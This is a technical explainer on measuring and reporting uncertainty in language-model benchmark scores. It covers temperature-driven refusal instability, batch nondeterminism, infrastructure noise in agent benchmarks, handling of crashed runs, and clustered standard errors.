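In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how temperature affects refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model responded to each prompt at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt "flipped" at a given temperature if its five responses did not all get the same label.

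| Temperature | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.1% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Flips became more common as the temperature rose, though for Qwen 3 nearly all of the increase came between 0 and 0.3. Some flips were between refusing and partly complying, a distinction many safety tests would not make. Over all 20 responses to each prompt, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

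A flip rate is not a variance, and it grows with the number of runs. A prompt with a 10% chance of compliance will flip in about 41% of sets of five runs and 88% of sets of twenty. It does put a limit on the rerun variance, though. With two labels and five independent runs, the chance that item i flips is 5v(1 − v), where v = p_i(1 − p_i). Since v is never more than 0.25, the rerun variance can be at most the flip rate divided by 3.75. (Larsen's three labels don't weaken this limit, because merging two of them can only remove flips.)

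For Llama at temperature 1, the limit is 0.236 / 3.75 = 0.063, so the standard error from rerun noise is at most about 0.85 points for a single full run of 876 prompts. Nearly a quarter of the prompts changed label, but the overall score would typically move by less than a point because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. If anything short of a refusal counts as a failure, Llama failed about 21% of the time, and the standard error for new prompts of the same kind is about 1.4 points. The choice of prompts contributes more to that error than reruns do. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once isn't enough for a reliable safety assessment. That is fair for determining whether a model refuses a particular prompt, but less so for estimating its average refusal rate.

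Instability varied by topic. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. He found that 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. These categories are rough because he sorted prompts by keyword. Still, a test with fewer copyright requests would presumably have had much less rerun noise.

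#### Why prompts flipped at temperature zero

Between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped even under greedy decoding, which should give the same response every time. They flipped partly because the responses themselves varied, since small differences in the machines' arithmetic can change which token has the highest probability. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%.

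The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also added noise. Larsen left it at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently each time. He checked this on prompts where all five responses were identical. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The true number is probably higher, because this check cannot detect judge noise where the responses differed. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it alone could produce about 50 flips, though prompts with identical responses may not be typical.

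When an evaluator reruns both the model and the judge, the rerun variance includes noise from both. This variance is correct for an error bar on the published score but misleading as a measure of how erratic the model is. Judging the same responses twice separates the two kinds of noise with little extra work.

It is hard to say how far these results extend to leading models. Larsen tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters and notes that larger or closed models may be more or less stable. He also made no attempt to disguise the requests, and he used only five seeds, which are few for estimating any one prompt's p_i.

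### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

For some tests, an evaluator can remove rerun noise without changing the model's behaviour. If the model must answer a multiple-choice question with its first token, and the interface reports token probabilities, the probability of the correct token is p_i. Miller recommends using it as the item's score. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of 0.7 then scores 0.7, instead of 1 on some runs and 0 on others.

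This gives the result of unlimited reruns from a single run. In the evenly spread example, the variance falls by two thirds, from 1/4 to 1/12. The expected score is still the one at temperature 1, so this avoids the kind of bias that greedy decoding introduces.

The method fails when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning, which is itself sampled, so reading off the last token's probability would remove only the randomness in the last step. The method also rarely works for tests of harmful behaviour, because a judge usually has to read the whole response. In these cases Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and running each item enough times that the rerun variance divided by K is much smaller than the item variance.

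### Choosing a temperature, where there is a choice

Changing the temperature is legitimate when the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the new setting. If a company runs an open model at temperature 0 in its product, a test at temperature 0 measures what its customers will get. The larger item variance is then a real property of the product, and the evaluator needs more items to average over it. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical deployments because they make responses more consistent, which is a reason to change the product's temperature and then test it at the new setting. More consistent responses are not necessarily safer, though. In his results the models complied least often at temperature 1 (3.0% of responses), possibly because hotter sampling produced less coherent text.

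The deployment temperature matters most when users can try again. Larsen found that, among the 454 model-prompt pairs where the model complied at least once in 20 responses, the median expected number of attempts before it complied was two. A single greedy run can miss such a prompt. Repeated runs at the temperature users face give an estimate of p_i, which can be used to calculate the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

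Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for many of the leading closed models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting, and requests for token probabilities, unless they turn reasoning off. They can do so with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and warns that some values return an error. Some values can also return an error with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A November entry in those notes implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values. On Amazon's cloud service, temperature must be either 1.0 or omitted, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page.

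At first, Google only advised against lowering the temperature. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. An evaluator who lowered the temperature to reduce noise might therefore be measuring a fault that ordinary users never encounter. The software developer Schmalbach reports that two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept a temperature setting but ignore it, and that Google plans for future generations to return an error if one is set.

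Silent acceptance is the worse outcome for an evaluator, because a test script written for older models would run without an error, and results reported as "at temperature 0" would come from the default temperature. Anyone who then ran each item only once, believing the model to be nearly deterministic, would have no estimate of the rerun noise. Sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at each of two temperatures would usually expose the problem, because the responses should vary less at the lower temperature if the setting takes effect.

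Evaluators who run open models on their own machines can still set any temperature, as Larsen did. This can mislead comparisons, because a greedy open model and a closed model at temperature 1 differ in rerun variance, and possibly in bias, for reasons unrelated to which is better or safer. Testing each model at the setting its users get avoids the bias, and repeated runs can reduce the remaining rerun noise.

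## Why do scores change when the model and settings stay the same?

Larsen's models gave different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Arithmetic on the servers causes this variation, which affects most models accessed through a shared service. Agents' results can also vary because the machine an agent works on can run out of memory or time. Much of the resulting variation is ordinary rerun noise, but some of it moves an entire run up or down, or biases every run made with one set-up. The error bars described so far don't cover those effects.

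### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model's logits come from sums with thousands of terms, computed by *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a kernel adds the numbers. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. The batch size depends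 on how many other people are using the server, which an outside evaluator can't see or control.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation to the way requests are grouped into batches. An identical batch would give identical answers, but a user's request is rarely processed in the same batch twice. A more common explanation was that a chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got exactly the same result every time, so parallel computing alone doesn't produce the variation.

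The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. A model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the rest of the two answers could then differ greatly.

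Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

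Batch-invariant kernels slow the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse problem for shared services. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. Newer methods slow the server less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and doesn't change the kernels. This added 5.4% to 6.9% to response times in tests where batch-invariant kernels more than doubled them. *Detent* (2026) keeps the choice of kernels constant, which normally depends on the batch, and reports speeds close to normal.

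Repeatable answers help with debugging and let other people reproduce a result, but like a fixed seed, they don't make the score a better estimate.

### From different text to different scores

Different wording often leads to the same final answer, so 80 distinct completions don't necessarily mean the score is unstable. Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores varied when they ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding on 12 hardware configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 points on the 2024 AIME problems, but only 1.04 points on MATH500. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move its score much more than they would on MATH500.

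With FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds more finely, the two figures fell to zero and 0.12 points. The model's text differed between configurations on 2.2% of MATH500 problems, down from over 90%. However, FP32 doubled memory use and running time.

Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at temperature 0.7, averaging many runs per problem on each of six configurations. They attributed most of the remaining spread to limited numerical precision, which seems too strong a conclusion because ordinary rerun noise would produce a similar spread. If the rerun variance on AIME is 0.1, the average of 64 runs on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.1 / 1,920), or 0.7 points. The four models' BF16 scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.9 points. For the model with the 9.15-point spread under greedy decoding, the spread with 64 samples was larger in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37). When sampling,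 a change of hardware probably acts much like a change of seed, and an evaluator who makes several runs per item has already accounted for this variation.

Batching can also turn a refusal into compliance, though rarely. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed the batch conditions for three small models. The automatic labels changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, and a wider test of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than capability labels.

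Kadadekar then reran 55 of the changed cases. The label changed again in 22 of them with standard kernels and in none with batch-invariant ones, so the batch seems to be the cause. A change in 0.16% of labels can move a harmful response rate by at most 0.16 points, which is negligible next to the standard errors of 1 to 2 points in the earlier examples. Such a change could still matter to a developer who needs to know whether the model always refuses a particular request. The models were small, and Kadadekar was the only reviewer.

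### Agents and the machines they work on

An agent takes many steps, each depending on the ones before, so a small early difference has more time to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points between full runs, and that pairs of attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one pair at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens in both attempts, then planned either to "search for" a piece of code or to "check" the source code. The first attempt searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

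Greedy decoding delayed these divergences but didn't make the scores steadier. For one model, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. But the standard deviation of full-run scores wasn't lower at temperature 0 for any of the six combinations of model and agent software, and it was higher for four. Ten full runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. Still, greedy decoding clearly didn't remove most of the rerun noise, although it would for a one-token answer.

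The agent's computer also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match those on the official leaderboard. Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processing power. The software that manages containers has one setting for the resources each container is guaranteed and another for the limit at which it is killed. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt, while the leaderboard's provider was more lenient.

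This led to the experiment with six resource settings. Raising the limit from the strictest setting to three times the specification cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the score was within noise (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap altogether cut errors only a little further, to 0.5%, but raised the score by almost another 4 points. The total gain over the strictest setting was 6 points (p < 0.01).

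The gain beyond three times the specification came mostly from new ways to solve the tasks. On a task about fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A resource limit can therefore favour one model over another, and the uncapped test measures a somewhat different ability from the strict one.

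Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where it ran 227 problems ten times each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If the rerun variance there is about 0.08 and each setting had its own ten runs, the standard error of that gain is about 0.8 points, so the evidence suggests an effect but isn't conclusive. Similarly, the "within noise" result on Terminal-Bench doesn't establish that the limit had no effect, and Anthropic puts the spread across moderate settings at just under 2 points.

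Time limits can matter even more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools. Two harnesses running GPT 5.4 scored 20 points apart on Terminal-Bench under the default time limit, and a longer limit closed the gap. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the longer limit shrank the gap from 30 points to 5. More than half of all failed attempts at the default limit were timeouts, so much of the difference between harnesses was in speed.

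In 2026 the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the benchmark for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Any change to the agent's resources now requires a new major version, and the team no longer treats scores from the old version as comparable.

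### Variation that more items will not remove

How each source of variation affects an error bar depends on whether it changes item scores separately, shifts many of them together, or stays the same in every run.

| Kind of variation | Example | Do more items reduce it? | Do more full runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on each item | A near-tied token goes the other way | Yes | Yes |
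| Shared run effect | A slow server causes timeouts throughout one evening's run | No | Yes, if the runs take place under different conditions |
| Fixed configuration difference | One evaluator's memory limit is always tighter | No | No |

Wang's division of the total variance into item variance and rerun noise covers the first row of the table. A shared run effect adds a further term. Let τ be the standard deviation of the shared effect from one full run to the next. With K full runs on separate occasions,

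variance of the score = (item variance + rerun variance / K) / N + τ² / K

The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the item averages, so it misses the last term, τ² / K. If a slow server lowers every item's pass rate by 3 points, the differences between items stay the same, and so does the standard error. If all K runs take place on the same evening, while the server is slow, they share one shift, and the last term is τ² instead.

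A fixed configuration difference is a bias, so it doesn't appear in the formula. If an evaluator always uses the strict memory limit, every run scores too low by a similar amount. The scores therefore agree closely with each other, and the evaluator can detect the problem only by trying a second set-up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, looked for such differences between companies that host the same open models. It ran GPQA-Diamond four times per model with each host and found differences for every model it tested. Some hosts rejected requests that came too quickly, and others cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so performance was the same at low, medium and high. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers in this test. It normally reruns failed requests until almost none remain, which would remove some of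 the differences but not those caused by shortened answers or ignored settings.

### A check for shared run effects

Comparing the two estimates of rerun noise, one from the runs of each item and one from the full-run scores, can measure a shared run effect as well as reveal it. Any excess in the second is an estimate of τ²:

τ² = observed variance of full-run scores − rerun variance / N

Suppose there are 500 items and the rerun variance, estimated from the runs of each item, is 0.08. Independent noise alone would give the full-run score a standard deviation of √(0.08 / 500), or about 1.26 points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.5 points, the shared effect has a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.26²), or about 2.2 points. With 5,000 items, independent noise would fall to 0.4 points, but the scores would still vary by about 2.2. An average correlation of only 0.006 between the results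 of different items in the same run is enough to produce a shared effect of this size.

The check needs a fair number of full runs. If the true spread is twice the prediction, as in this example, a test at the usual 5% level would detect it a little less than half the time with three full runs, about two thirds of the time with five, and about nine times in ten with ten. The runs must also cover different conditions, because a shift that affects all of them equally does not change their spread.

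Figures published by Bjarnason and colleagues are enough for a rough version of this check. With one of their two agent set-ups, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. They estimate that if it made five attempts at each task, at least one would succeed on 52.9% of tasks and all five would succeed on 15.5%. If the p_i follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), these figures imply a rerun variance of about 0.09. The predicted standard deviation of the score is then 1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with an observed 1.5. For Devstral-2, the same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.2 points, compared with an observed 1.1. So the large swings in this study look like independent noise on each task, which more tasks would have reduced, although a small shared effect could go undetected in ten runs.

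The 9.15-point spread that Yuan and colleagues found on AIME is harder to interpret. Even if a model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, independent noise would produce a standard deviation of only √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. Few problems are likely to be that uncertain under greedy decoding. Either the 12 configurations varied unusually widely by chance, or some were consistently worse than others.

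Evaluators can also create shared effects through the way they set random seeds. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model tends to get the same groups of questions right or wrong together in one full run. He found no sign of this in 12 sets of runs where every answer had its own random seed, though his test could have missed small groups. Clear groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared one seed, because the model then received the same random numbers for every question. A draw that favoured the letter B therefore favoured it throughout the run.

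Such a draw raises the score on questions whose answer is B and lowers it on the others. The total may hardly change, so the effect can be invisible in the spread of full-run scores, but Ali detects it by comparing individual questions. It could matter a great deal on a test where most correct answers share a letter, or where "yes" is always the unsafe answer. Giving each answer its own seed avoids the problem with no drawback. Ali's experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

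### Do hosted models vary with the time of day?

The best evidence for a time effect comes from a single physics problem. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave the problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. Scores followed daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance over time. The highest and lowest points of the combined cycle differed by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

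The 20% is probably too high because it adds up the cycles that stood out most, and some cycles stand out partly by chance. Results from a single test problem also can't show whether different items rise and fall together, which would make this a shared run effect. If each item had its own cycle, the effects would partly cancel over a large test.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times in ways that lower quality, but they didn't observe this directly. Anthropic says it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates on agent tests fluctuate with the time of day, probably because response times do. This is consistent with its statement, since slow responses can push an agent past its time limit without any change in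 the model.

Faults can have the same effect as load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. An evaluator who ran a whole test while answers were degraded would have got a low score, and the usual error bar would not have shown the problem.

Daily testing could catch such episodes. *GardenBench* (2026) gives models the same tests every day, and over two weeks in August 2026 the scores fluctuated enough to change the ranking. But independent noise can also reorder closely matched models. The daily scores would have to vary more than the rerun variance predicts to show that the models or their servers had changed.

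### Giving both models the same conditions

The simplest way to protect a comparison is to test both models with the same hardware, harness, time limits and memory limits, and to publish those settings. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources an attempt is guaranteed and the limit above which it is killed. It recommends setting the two far enough apart that spikes in usage don't end an attempt, but close enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points on agent benchmarks until evaluators document and match their settings.

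Even with matched settings, two models' scores can differ because one model ran on a day when scores tended to be higher. If the shared effect has a standard deviation of 2.2 points and each model gets one full run, the shifts alone give the gap a standard error of 2.2 × √2, or 3.1 points. *Interleaving* the runs, which means alternating between the models throughout the test, exposes both to nearly the same conditions, so much of the shift cancels.

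Researchers who measure computer performance have met this problem too. In *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, Abedi and Brecht used a month of speed measurements from Amazon's cloud to compare a system with itself. When they took 20 measurements labelled A and then 20 labelled B, the 95% intervals sometimes did not overlap, and the identical systems appeared to differ by as much as 37.8%. Alternating A and B removed most of these false differences, but it failed during one stretch when the machines' speed rose and fell in step with the alternation. Putting A and B in a new random order in each round removed the false differences there too.

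For language models, the equivalent is to send each item to both models at nearly the same time, in random order. This cancels problems on the evaluator's side, such as an overloaded machine running the containers. It can't cancel a slowdown at one company if the other model runs on a different company's servers. To average out those effects, the evaluator has to spread full runs over several days, ideally including weekdays and weekends. Four full runs on separate days would cut a shared effect of 2.2 points to 1.1 if the days are independent, while four runs in one afternoon might not reduce it at all.

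### What to do with attempts that crash

Evaluators should record infrastructure failures separately from the model's own failures. Otherwise a drop in the score could come from a worse model or from server problems. Leaving crashed attempts out of the score can also bias it.

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts, fails 34 and crashes on 6. Counting the crashes as failures gives a pass rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 60/94, or 63.8%. Leaving them out is right only if the agent would have passed the crashed attempts as often as the others. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, so counting them as failures would have been closer to the true pass rate. The agent may also have caused the crash, for example by installing more software than the memory could hold.

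In *InfraBench* (2026), evaluators retry a run without recording a score if the environment fails to start. Once the agent starts work, everything counts, including timeouts and damage the agent does to its own environment, so an agent can't get another try by breaking something. This rule is hard to exploit, but any server fault that happens midway also counts against the agent.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) sorts failures by cause instead. Running out of memory or time counts against the agent, while a lost connection to the model leads to a new or continued run. For eight agents, it needed 768 scored runs and discarded 215 attempts because of connection failures and 108 because of cancellations. It never chose which runs to count based on their scores, which prevents the most obvious bias. However, any scheme that restarts interrupted attempts from scratch may still be biased toward short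 attempts, because long ones have more time to be interrupted.

An evaluator can bound the possible bias from missing runs by reporting the score both with those runs excluded and with them counted as failures. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, reports its *coverage*, the share of planned runs that received a score. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received a score, so the missing runs could change the overall pass rate by at most about half a percentage point. For one comparison, it also counts every missing run as a failure.

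The possible bias is larger when more runs are missing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, even with no rerun noise.

In a safety test, counting crashes as failures to complete the task could make a model look better. If a connection drops before the model answers a harmful request, the record contains no harmful response, and a poorly written script might count the missing response as a refusal. *From Evidence to Action* explicitly rules this out for its agents. The cautious approach is to count every missing response as harmful, as one would count every crash as a failure in other tests, and report how much the harmful response rate rises.

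## What if the test items are related to each other?

The error bars so far also assume that the test-writer draws each item separately. Many tests break this assumption. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a safety test may put one harmful request in ten different wordings. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. The tenth answer therefore adds less information than an answer to an unrelated item would. Items drawn together like this form a *cluster*. (The runs of a single item are a cluster too, which is why pooling them gives the wrong standard error.)

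Suppose the 400 harmful requests in the running example are 40 requests, each in ten wordings. Model A complies with every wording of four requests and refuses every wording of the other 36. It scores 10%, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. But the test-writer made only 40 independent choices, so the standard error should be calculated for 40 items, which gives √(0.10 × 0.90 / 40), or 4.7 points. The 95% interval then runs from 0.7% to 19.3%, instead of 7.1% to 12.9%.

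### The clustered standard error

Items in a real cluster are usually neither identical nor unrelated. The formula that Miller recommends covers everything in between. Let s_ic be the score on item i in cluster c, averaged over its runs, and let s̄ be the overall score:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The first term, SE², is the square of the ordinary standard error. The second term takes every pair of different items in the same cluster and multiplies their differences from the overall score. If both items are above that score or both are below it, the product is positive and the error bar grows.

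An easier way to compute the same thing is to add up the distances within each cluster, square each total, sum the squares, divide by N² and take the square root. In the example, each request that model A complied with has ten distances of 0.9, which add up to 9, and 9² is 81. Each refused request has ten distances of −0.1, which add up to −1, and (−1)² is 1. The sum is 4 × 81 + 36 × 1 = 360, and √(360 / 400²) is 0.047, or 4.7 points again. Each cluster counts as one item here because the items within it are perfectly correlated.

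If items in the same cluster are no more alike than items in different clusters, the positive and negative products cancel on average, leaving the ordinary formula. The clustered standard error can also be smaller than the ordinary one. Suppose every passage has one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", and a model always answers "yes". It will score exactly 50% on any set of passages, so the correct standard error is zero.

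Some evaluators instead fit a *random-intercept model*, which gives each cluster its own random shift and estimates how much the shifts vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this matches Miller's formula if items are equally correlated in every cluster. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, but the random-intercept model only approximates it with a single average.

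### How many independent questions a benchmark is worth

When all clusters have the same size m, the clustered variance is larger than the ordinary variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation of items within a cluster. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated items that would give an equally precise score.

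Miller measured both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each school math problem in ten languages. The last three columns follow from the measured ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Design effect | Implied ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
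| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | up to 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | up to 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 710 |

For MGSM, the ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62. The clustered error was 1.88 times as large, so the variance was 1.88², or about 3.5, times as large. With ten questions per cluster, 1 + 9ρ = 3.5, so the within-cluster correlation ρ is about 0.28. The 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 2,500 / 3.5, or roughly 700, unrelated ones.

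Translating the same problems into more languages would do little to increase the effective sample size. With 100 languages, MGSM would have 25,000 questions but an effective sample size of only about 870, and no number of languages could raise it above 250 / 0.28, or about 890. Doubling the number of problems would double the effective sample size.

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is less precise because it has fewer passages and more questions about each one. The values of ρ for these two benchmarks are upper limits because they were calculated as if all clusters were the same size. When sizes vary, *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) replaces m − 1 with m̄ − 1 + V/m̄, where m̄ is the average cluster size and V is the variance of the sizes. If the number of questions per DROP passage had a standard deviation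 as large as its average of 16, DROP's ρ would be only about 0.26.

Even a small ρ can make ordinary standard errors much too small when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller describe a wage study of 18,946 workers in 49 American states, where the correlation within a state was only 0.032. With an average of 387 workers per state, the design effect was 13.3, so the correct standard errors for state-level effects were 3.7 times the ordinary ones. A safety test with hundreds of variants of each scenario could have the same problem, even if the variants looked very different.

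### Which grouping to use

The items in a test usually fall into several groupings, such as passage, topic, author and difficulty, and results may be correlated within all of them. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that it is a mistake to compute the clustered standard error for each grouping and keep the largest. For a test score, whether to cluster depends on how the items were sampled. If the test-writer first picked some clusters from a larger population and then picked items within them, the error bar has to allow for the clusters that weren't picked. This allowance isn't needed when the test includes every cluster in the population, even if results within clusters are strongly correlated.

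Suppose a test has 100 questions in each of ten academic subjects. A model scores 70%, and its scores on the ten subjects have a standard deviation of 10 points. The ordinary standard error is about 1.4 points, and clustering by subject raises it to 3.2. Which figure is right depends on the claim being made, since the data are the same either way. If the claim is about these ten subjects, 1.4 is right, because a new version of the test would cover the same ten. If it is about academic subjects in general, 3.2 is right, because the ten are a sample of those subjects.

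Economists used to advise clustering by the largest sensible groups to be safe. Abadie and colleagues used simulated data to show that this can make intervals far too wide. They drew people at random from a population of 100 clusters, all of which appeared in the sample, and estimated the average effect of a treatment that helped in some clusters and harmed in others. Intervals calculated without clustering were accurate.

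One way to identify clusters in an AI evaluation is to imagine someone rebuilding the test and ask what they would pick first. This would be the passage in a reading test, the original request in a set of reworded requests, the template in a set of generated tasks, and the conversation in an audit of chatbots' political behaviour. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treated the three answers in each conversation as independent in its main results, then recomputed the standard errors with each conversation as a cluster. Most of the standard errors for mirroring, the extent to which assistants reflect a user's views, became larger.

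MGSM items can be grouped by problem or by language, and these groupings cross because every problem appears in every language. Clustering by problem supports a claim about new problems in the same ten languages. A claim about other languages would also require treating the ten languages as a small sample of languages.

### Families, tasks and attempts

Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters. METR's time-horizon estimates come from 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and each model attempts most tasks about eight times. Attempts at the same task are far from independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent once the task's length was known.

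METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length, so no simple formula gives the horizon's standard error. METR instead uses the nested bootstrap mentioned earlier, which redraws families, then tasks, then attempts. Each time, it refits the curve and records the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The middle 95% of these lengths form the interval. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 repetitions. To keep large families from dominating the fit, METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

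The intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. More attempts would not have narrowed it much, because the main problem was that there were too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

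These intervals are meant for claims about new families of tasks, so they are too wide for questions about the same tasks. METR ran the same tasks on two software platforms, and the estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes on one (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on the other (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but o3 did significantly better on the first platform in a task-by-task comparison.

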